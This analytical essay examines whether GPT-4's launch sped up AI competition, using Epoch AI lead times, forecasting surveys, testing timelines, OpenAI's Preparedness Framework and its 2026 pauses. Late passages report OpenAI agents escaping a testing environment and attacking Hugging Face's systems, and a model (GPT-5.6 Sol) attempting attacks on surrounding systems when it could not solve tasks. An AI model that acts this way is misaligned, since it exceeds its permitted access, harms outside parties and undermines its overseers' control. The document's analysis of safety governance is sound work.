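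Adler, too, was speaking about the industry in general, not GPT-4's launch date. His description resembles the equilibrium in the racing models. He hoped AI companies would be candid about the regulation needed to stop the race. If he was right about the equilibrium, a six-month delay by OpenAI could have postponed some of the pressure on its rivals but would not have removed their reasons to cut corners.

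## Whether competition sped up after the launch (2023–2026)

Competition between AI developers sped up and drew in more companies in the three years after GPT-4's launch. It is hard to say how much GPT-4 contributed, because ChatGPT had already alarmed OpenAI's rivals, and several of the models they released in 2023 were in training before GPT-4 launched on 14 March.

OpenAI has not published the indicators its forecasters considered, so the ones used here are the author's choice. The indicators for the pace of competition are the time rivals took to match GPT-4, the arrival of new companies and the money invested. Those for AI timelines are surveys and forecasting platforms, and those for safety standards and norms are testing and disclosure. Other indicators might give a different answer.

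### How long rivals took to match GPT-4

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for a language model's ability. GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Anthropic didn't announce Claude 3 Opus until 4 March, so the real lead was a few days longer. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026. Half of their leads lasted less than about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

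Google could claim to have caught up sooner. It announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023, 267 days after GPT-4's launch, and reported a score of 90.0% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against GPT-4's 86.4%. But Google had let Gemini reason through each question many times. Gemini scored 83.7% under the conditions OpenAI had used for GPT-4. The public couldn't use Gemini Ultra until February 2024.

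The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two interpretations of Epoch AI's data: rivals needed a long time to match an unusually strong model, and competition has become much fiercer since. The short leads exaggerate the change somewhat, because OpenAI sometimes overtook itself, as when o1 replaced o1-mini in the lead and GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, however small. In its mid-2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

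Even so, in the 2013 racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader seven weeks ahead has less room for safety precautions than one a year ahead. The narrowing of the lead since 2024 is therefore the kind of change that would have worried them.

GPT-4 kept its lead for a long time, but its launch could still have affected rivals. A company that changed its plans in March 2023 had to buy chips, gather data, and train and test a model, which might well have taken a year. The timing of Claude 3 Opus is consistent with such a response, but Anthropic might also have finished the model by then without changing its plans.

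### New companies, a merger and money

Google opened Bard to some members of the public on 21 March 2023, a week after GPT-4's launch. On 20 April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had long worked separately, and had the combined group build Gemini.

New competitors also appeared. Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded Mistral AI in France in April 2023 and raised €105 million by June, before they had a product. Elon Musk announced xAI in July. In China, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both started in 2023. All four companies later released models that Epoch AI tracks.

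Established rivals raised far more. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion in the company. In May 2023, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, forecast quarterly revenue of $11 billion, about 50% more than analysts expected.

Some of the decisions behind these events came before GPT-4's launch. Musk registered xAI on 9 March, five days before the launch. Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January, and Google had already bought a stake in Anthropic. Pichai had ordered a response to ChatGPT months before he merged the laboratories.

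GPT-4 is more likely to have helped Mistral raise money, because investors had just seen the model when they backed a team with no product of its own. But they had also seen ChatGPT and Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

### How expected timelines moved

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date by which researchers as a group gave this a 50% chance moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years closer in the 2023 survey.

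Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and have them scored, moved even more. Metaculus has questions about two kinds of general AI. The weaker kind must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of a college entrance exam from a picture and explore every room of a difficult video game. The stronger kind must also pass a two-hour test in which people try to expose it as a machine, and assemble a car from instructions.

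| Event | Forecast in 2022 | Forecast in 2023 | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (AI Impacts) | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 (December 2024) |
| Machines can do every occupation (AI Impacts) | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 (December 2024) |
| Weaker general AI (Metaculus) | October 2042 | January 2026 | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Stronger general AI (Metaculus) | Mid-2057 | October 2031 | October 2032 (July 2026) |

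The Metaculus figures for 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after GPT-4's launch. The AI Impacts figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on a survey that AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

The forecast dates moved sharply around the time of GPT-4's launch, but that is poor evidence that the launch moved them. AI Impacts ran one survey in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and the next in October 2023, after both ChatGPT and GPT-4 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the surveys can't separate the effects of the two launches.

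Metaculus collects forecasts continuously, and much of the shift in its AGI forecasts seems to have come too early for the launch to have caused it. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) pointed out the new dates on LessWrong ten days after the launch. A commenter plotted the forecasts for stronger general AI, and others saw that the predicted dates had drifted later during 2021, then started moving sharply earlier around the turn of 2022. One thought that most of this move happened in early 2022 and that the forecasts had been fairly flat since. If so, most of the change came before the public had seen ChatGPT or GPT-4.

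Forecasts can also change without AI progress getting any faster, because forecasters may learn that AI is further along than they thought. GPT-4 had existed since August 2022, and outsiders learned from its launch how far OpenAI had got. The researchers surveyed in mid-2022 expected AI to need years to write a good high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. They had good reason to revise their dates even if no company changed its plans.

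The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than any launch. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers predicted that every occupation would be automated 56 years after machines could do every task, and it isn't clear why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns about the effect of wording and about samples that may favour people who are optimistic about AI. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the AI Impacts survey replied, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

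Metaculus forecasters seem to have shortened their timelines too much in 2023. They had expected the weaker kind of general AI in January 2026, but it had not arrived by then. By early 2025, the forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had already moved to October 2027, and it has since moved later still. The forecast dates for both kinds of general AI are still much earlier than they were in early 2022.

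Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The survey was small, and it defined AGI as AI that at least matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. That definition is much easier to meet than the one AI Impacts uses.

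### Safety standards and norms

There is less evidence about whether rivals took less care after GPT-4, partly because few developers disclose how long they test their models.

The most direct evidence concerns Google. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that staff who assessed Bard's risks that March had concluded it wasn't ready, and that the head of their group overruled them. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental release. By both accounts, Google released the chatbot after its own reviewers had objected. But Google had promised Bard in February in response to ChatGPT, so the pressure to release it began before GPT-4.

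Google also became more secretive. In 2022 it disclosed that its language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters, but it left the size of PaLM 2 out of its May 2023 technical report. OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4 two months earlier. Google may have been copying OpenAI, or it may have decided independently that the information had become too valuable to disclose. Meta, by contrast, published the size of Llama 2 that July and let people download the model.

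Later releases suggest that publishing safety information at launch never became a firm norm. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. The delays don't show that either company skipped tests, but until the cards came out, outsiders had to decide without them whether to trust models that people were already using.

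Other changes after March 2023 made developers more careful, at least on paper:

- Seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House in July 2023 that they would have their models tested before release.
- Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied the safeguards it needed to what its models could do.
- Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in 2024 the two institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.
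- Sixteen companies, including one from China, agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

Almost none of this existed when OpenAI launched GPT-4. The launch may have helped bring it about by showing governments and the public what the technology could do, as Altman had hoped early releases would. If so, a delay might have postponed some safety measures as well as some of the racing.

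These measures don't cancel out the evidence of haste, because a company can adopt a new safety policy and still have less time to carry it out. The promises were also voluntary. Developers put more safety standards in writing, but it is unclear whether each model received more care than it would have in a slower market.

### Demand for competitors abroad

OpenAI predicted that GPT-4's main international effect would be to increase demand for competitor products in other countries. Such demand did grow, although GPT-4 was only one possible cause.

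Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's launch. Its chief executive showed recorded demonstrations instead of live ones, and the company's shares fell during the event. Baidu had announced the chatbot in February, so it can't have been a response to GPT-4, but GPT-4 probably led investors to judge it by a higher standard. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the Chinese public on 31 August, after new rules on such services took effect.

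OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT or GPT-4 in China, so people there who wanted a similar product had a reason to use a local one. Delaying GPT-4 would not have affected the demand that ChatGPT had created, or the Chinese government's wish for technology that the United States could not cut off.

Chinese developers later came close to the leading American ones. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2, close to the 153.4 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six months earlier. The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have let people download several of their strongest models, so they also compete for users outside China.

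Some governments paid for models of their own. The Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government funds, released Falcon-40B in May 2023. In April 2023, Britain set aside £100 million for a taskforce whose aims included building the country's own capability in large AI models. The taskforce turned to safety within months and became Britain's AI safety institute.

Falcon is weak evidence for OpenAI's prediction because the institute started training Falcon-40B in December 2022, before GPT-4's launch, and had already released a large Arabic language model that year. The British taskforce is better evidence because the government announced it six weeks after the launch, but ministers were also reacting to ChatGPT.

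### Other reasons the race sped up

Nearly all the executives and investors who reacted to GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 had already seen ChatGPT. GPT-4's main effect may have been to show that spending more money on a bigger model could produce a much better one.

The supply of chips and capital was also growing independently of the launch. Companies had been training models with more and more computing power for a decade, and OpenAI had begun work on GPT-4 long before ChatGPT's popularity could justify the spending. Rivals who believed that larger models would keep improving had a reason to build them regardless of when OpenAI launched GPT-4.

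Epoch AI found that progress sped up sharply in April 2024, about a year after GPT-4's launch in March 2023. The best score on its index had been rising by about 8 points a year, and afterwards rose by about 15 points a year. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people, shows a similar acceleration from October 2024. Epoch AI links the change roughly to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to greater use of reinforcement learning.

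On this account, GPT-4's launch played at most an indirect role. Reasoning models came from a new method, and OpenAI released the first prominent one. But the companies that adopted the method quickly could do so partly because they had bought chips and hired researchers since 2023. Epoch AI also warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so a smaller change around GPT-4's launch could easily have gone undetected.

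### What a six-month delay could have changed

A later launch could not have affected work that rivals had already finished. Several competing models were complete or well advanced when GPT-4 came out:

| Model | Developer | Release | State in mid-March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 14 March 2023 | Finished |
| Ernie Bot | Baidu | 16 March 2023 (presentation) | Ready to demonstrate |
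| PaLM 2 | Google | 10 May 2023 | Probably near completion |
| Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute | May 2023 | Main training finished |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 18 July 2023 | In training since January |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google | 6 December 2023 | Planned or in early development |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | Main training not finished |

The first five would probably have arrived before mid-September whatever OpenAI did. None of them matched GPT-4, so OpenAI would still have launched the strongest model on the market. A delay could have affected Gemini and Claude 3 Opus more. Google was still training Gemini in May 2023, and Claude 3 Opus was trained on data up to August, so their developers had time to change the models' size, budget or deadline after seeing GPT-4.

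Suppose that launching GPT-4 on 14 September, 184 days later, would have postponed Claude 3 Opus by d days. On Epoch AI's dates, GPT-4's lead would then have lasted

352 − 184 + d = 168 + d days.

If Anthropic had kept to its schedule, d would be 0 and OpenAI's lead would fall to 168 days. If Anthropic's project had depended entirely on seeing GPT-4, d would be 184, the lead would stay at 352 days and Claude 3 Opus would arrive on 31 August 2024. With d at 60, it would arrive on 29 April and the lead would be 228 days. For any d between 0 and 184, the next leading model would arrive later than it actually did, but OpenAI's lead would be shorter.

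The true d was probably well below 184, since Anthropic was already building and selling models and had strong reasons to improve them. It may have been more than 0, because GPT-4 gave Anthropic a target and made it easier to raise money. Nobody outside the company can estimate it reliably.

The launch's effect on competition is hard to isolate because every developer learned of GPT-4 on the same day, leaving no unaffected rivals for comparison. Comparing the months before and after the launch doesn't solve this, because ChatGPT's release also affected competition in that period. A prediction market on what would happen if GPT-4 launched in September wouldn't have settled the question either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions that such markets have to refund bets when the condition isn't met.

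The dates that companies have made public show only what they released and when. The effect of the launch would be much clearer if internal planning documents from Google or Anthropic showed larger budgets or earlier deadlines in the weeks after 14 March and gave GPT-4 as the reason.

### The case that the forecasters were right

OpenAI reported that the forecasters expected a delay to reduce acceleration, not stop it, so their forecast would be right even if a delay slowed only a few rivals by a few weeks.

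GPT-4 gave rivals' executives a better argument for buying chips than ChatGPT had. If OpenAI had launched it six months later, some of their orders would have been smaller or later. Because training a model takes months, the later orders would have delayed their models.

The launch also made it easier for others to train smaller models, because in April 2023 researchers at Microsoft published a collection of GPT-4's answers that anyone could use as training data. Developers would not have had that shortcut if OpenAI had held GPT-4 back and Microsoft had kept its own access private.

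Google was already in a hurry in early 2023, but it could still spend more, and it merged its laboratories only after the launch. Its hurry is therefore not a strong objection to the view that delaying GPT-4 could have slowed competition. A delay could have made more difference to other companies and their investors, who had not yet committed themselves.

### The case that a delay would have mattered little

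By March 2023 the largest rivals had already decided to compete. Google was rushing to release Bard, Anthropic had a finished chatbot, Meta was training Llama 2 and Baidu had scheduled its launch event. Investors already knew that ChatGPT had 100 million users, and anyone with access to Bing could try GPT-4. Delaying the launch until September would mainly have withheld the model's name, its test scores and direct access to it.

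In September, GPT-4 would also have entered a market with more chips and money. With a lead closer to 168 days than 352, OpenAI might have felt more pressure to hurry its next model.

The launch date matters less over a longer period. Reasoning models changed the measured pace of progress more than anything visible around March 2023, and the research behind them would probably have continued regardless of the launch date. If delaying the launch had postponed rivals' models by two months, the effect would have been noticeable in early 2024 but very hard to find by 2026.

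This is a strong argument about how large the effect was and how long it lasted, but it does not contradict OpenAI's published forecast. A delay could have reduced acceleration for a year and made almost no difference after three years. Whether a year of slightly slower competition was worth giving up six months of GPT-4's revenue and benefits depends on what developers and governments would have done with the time.

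## How OpenAI weighed racing in later releases (2023–2026)

OpenAI said in the GPT-4 system card that it was developing "more reliable acceleration estimates". It does not appear to have published any, or to have repeated the forecasting exercise for a later launch. Its later risk assessments mostly concern what a model can do, either for a malicious user or by itself. When OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026, it gave security, monitoring and alignment (making a model behave as intended) as its reasons and did not mention racing.

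### Later system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles speech as well as text and images, in May 2024. In the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), "acceleration" means faster scientific progress. The card's case studies of effects on society cover emotional attachment to the model, health care, scientific research and use in languages with little training data.

Competitors' reactions were not among them, although GPT-4o could have affected rivals. It cost developers half as much as GPT-4 Turbo, its predecessor, which could have pushed rivals to cut their prices or hurry their next models. It also handled languages other than English much better. OpenAI had expected GPT-4 to increase foreign demand for local models, and this improvement could have reduced that demand.

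A model can also matter to rivals without seeming dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) described GPT-4.5 as the company's largest language model but not a "frontier" one, because it added no new frontier capabilities compared with OpenAI's reasoning models. The card also disclosed that GPT-4.5 was more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4. A competitor planning a large training run could use that figure to judge what was achievable, even though it has little bearing on whether the model could help a terrorist.

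An estimate of acceleration would have been most useful before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because other developers soon adopted its method. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that the company had convincing early results from this research in mid-2023. It released o1-preview more than a year later, in September 2024. He does not say that concern about racing contributed to the wait.

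OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to Pachocki, the main purpose was to avoid pressuring the model to make that reasoning look good, so that OpenAI could monitor it. A secondary purpose was to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. Preventing distillation slows imitation, so this launch decision could have reduced acceleration. But it also protected OpenAI's product, and DeepSeek still released a comparable reasoning model about four months later.

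### What the Preparedness Framework measures

Nine months after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI set out rules for dangerous models in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It would track four kinds of risk and rate each as low, medium, high or critical: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards kept every risk at medium or below, and could develop it further only if they kept every risk at high or below.

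The company also planned to forecast how these risks would grow, so that it had time to prepare, and to look for risks missing from the list. It could have used that process to add racing, but instead it shortened the list when it revised the framework in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The company has not published an assessment of racing against them, but a rough attempt suggests that racing would fail at least one:

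| Criterion | Does racing meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: frontier AI could lead to severe harm by an identifiable path | Probably, although the path depends on other companies' decisions |
| Measurable: tests of a model's capabilities closely track the harm | No, because testing a model does not reveal how rivals will react to it |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possibly, if a hurried developer causes a disaster |
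| Net new: the harm was not possible with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, because companies have long raced each other |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate or nobody can undo it | Partly, because lost time is gone but companies can raise their standards again |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework for similar reasons. It wrote that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. OpenAI has no similar substitute for racing, because its usage rules do not apply to its competitors.

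Persuasion is also an example of how law can add to the risks OpenAI assesses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, includes harmful manipulation among those risks. A regulator could similarly ask for an estimate of a launch's effect on competition.

The framework's category closest to acceleration is AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that OpenAI could make an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keep up that pace for several months. This measures accelerated AI timelines, but the speed comes from AI doing the research, not from companies reacting to a launch.

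By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to company figures that Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. This ratio measures effort, not progress, so it does not mean that research was going four times as fast. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

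### The clause about less careful rivals

The 2025 framework does deal with competitors in one place. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also

- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
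- publicly acknowledge the change
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

OpenAI says that the last condition is there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

The reasoning behind the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less when an attacker can simply use another company's model. Suppose that an attacker tries both models, that OpenAI's safeguards stop the attack with probability a and the rival's with probability b, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one model helps is

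1 − ab.

If b is 0.6, lowering a from 0.99 to 0.7 raises the attacker's chance from about 41% to 58%. If b is only 0.05, the same change raises it from about 95% to 96.5%. OpenAI's safeguards are stricter than the rival's in both cases, but the second is the only one in which OpenAI could argue that relaxing them adds little risk.

The conditions rule out the worst behaviour in the 2013 racing model because they bar OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But the standard depends on what rivals do, so if a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a lot. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has increased.

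Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which had drawn attention in a shorter version. OpenAI announced the revision in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, where it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" and gave the conditions in the next sentence. Someone who read only the first sentence would have thought the clause much looser than it is.

The clause also covers how OpenAI may respond to a rival's release, whereas OpenAI had asked its forecasters how rivals would respond to its own. If an OpenAI launch pushed a competitor to release a model without proper safeguards, the clause could let OpenAI relax its own safeguards in response to a problem it had helped cause. An acceleration forecast made before the launch might have warned OpenAI of that problem.

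### Time spent on testing

There is better evidence that competition shortened OpenAI's testing than that OpenAI tried to limit competition. The company released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks and had fitted them into a single week. It also reported that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's event.

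OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them.

OpenAI's own account of GPT-4o partly supports each side. OpenAI ran a final round of tests before the launch and rated the model's overall risk as medium, low enough to release under its rules. More than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June, mostly on its speech features, which came out after the text version. But two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested the model only after OpenAI had released the text version, so people would already have been using the model if either had found a serious danger. Apollo Research thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

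In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

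The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revised framework came out shortly after these reports. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it could now release better models more often, and so needed tests that could keep up. It would run automated tests on every model the framework covered and add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or extended work by experts, when it needed more evidence.

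Comparing days with months exaggerates the change somewhat. GPT-4's six months included work that made the model more useful, and a small update needs less testing than a large advance. Automated tests can also cover more in a day than people can, but they are less suited to finding a danger nobody has thought of, which human testers might discover in the second month.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, METR had an early version of the model for seven days, along with some of OpenAI's internal results, and ran what the company called "quick experiments". The system card also warns that outsiders can give only limited assurances about a model's safety if testing starts after training is complete.

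Together these accounts make it likely that competition reduced the time OpenAI spent on testing, at least for GPT-4o. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI released anything it should have held back. They also don't show how much of the pressure came from the race that GPT-4 may have intensified, since Google would have held its conference anyway.

### The delays of August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let them resume individually under stricter controls.

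A second reason for caution followed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

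On 18 August OpenAI described further pauses in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on 1 September it explained the terms of Astra's release in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). None of the three announcements gives racing as a reason for these measures:

| Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Pause in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Security after the Hugging Face attack |
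| Pause in Astra work that did not meet new controls | Security, because of Astra's possible hacking ability |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Security and monitoring |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August | Evidence of alignment, and a safer training environment |
| Later release of Astra, with advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers | Misuse, and unauthorised actions by the model |

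The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls, which fits the rule if those controls count as the required safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level.

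OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring its models used additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitored, a rare estimate of how much a precaution burdens a developer in a race.

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where the models could not solve a task but had a chance to attack the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests are OpenAI's own, and the company attributes the better behaviour largely to long-running research, so the results do not show what the pauses achieved.

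Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed work on a model because of its hacking ability. The delay was very different from the one OpenAI's forecasters had considered. OpenAI stopped some training as well as postponing a release, and the pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks rather than six months.

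OpenAI also announced Astra's possible hacking abilities nearly four weeks before releasing the model, instead of launching it quietly. On 1 September it added that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company wanted to be open about a danger, and people who defend computer systems needed the warning, but rivals and investors read the same announcements. While testing GPT-4, OpenAI had kept such information from competitors, but that secrecy also left the public uninformed.

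The pauses could have slowed the race as a side effect, by delaying OpenAI's next models. They could also have given competitors time to catch up. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of either effect with its announcements.

### Support for slowing the whole field

Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, three days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but he thought broader measures were needed. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards for developers, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

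In 2023, Altman preferred audits and safety standards to a six-month pause. Pachocki goes further and also wants slowdowns, at least until the standards exist.

He also said OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that improves itself because the company saw this as the only way to remain at the frontier, although he did not think that greatly speeding up research was the right choice for the field. This reasoning is close to the position in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and it keeps a race going even when the people in it would prefer to go slower.

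Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI. Kahn called this circular, because its solution to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI, and saw a tension between this argument and the call to slow down. The two are easier to reconcile if everyone slows down, because defenders can manage with weaker models when attackers are weaker too. If only OpenAI slows down, its defensive tools may fall behind what attackers can get elsewhere.

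Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow by themselves. The American government was unwilling to slow it for them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. In February 2026, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause.

Critics doubted that the companies meant what they said. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. If his account is right, OpenAI opposed state requirements close to those Pachocki wanted governments to impose. The company may have objected to the details of those bills or preferred national rules, but a developer that says only governments can slow the race has a particular responsibility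 not to obstruct them. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called for stronger government action, telling Axios that governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous AI.

### One company's delay in 2023 and in 2026

The forecasters had expected a delay by OpenAI alone to reduce acceleration, but by 2026 many people in the industry believed that no company could slow the race alone. Both views can be right, partly because reducing acceleration is a much more modest aim than ending a race and OpenAI's lead had shrunk.

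A delayed launch postpones the moment when the world sees a new capability only until another company demonstrates it. If OpenAI waits T days and its nearest rival is L days behind, the postponement is the smaller of the two:

min(T, L).

GPT-4 had a lead of 352 days, so delaying it by 184 days would have postponed the first public model of that strength by the full 184 days, even if no rival had changed its plans. With a lead of seven weeks, about the median since 2024, the same delay would postpone the first such model by only 49 days, and OpenAI would be behind for the remaining 135.

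This calculation leaves out Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in Bing, which would have reduced the effect in 2023. It also assumes that rivals do not respond to the delay. L would grow, and the delay would achieve more, if rivals felt safe enough to slow down too, but L would shrink if they sped up to overtake OpenAI.

Pachocki's hope for voluntary slowdowns depends on the first response being common. The forecasters' prediction about GPT-4 does little to show whether it is, because it concerned a company with a long lead whose rivals did not know exactly how far behind they were. Because OpenAI announced its pauses in 2026, its rivals could respond to the slowdown itself, which they could not have done if OpenAI had secretly delayed GPT-4.
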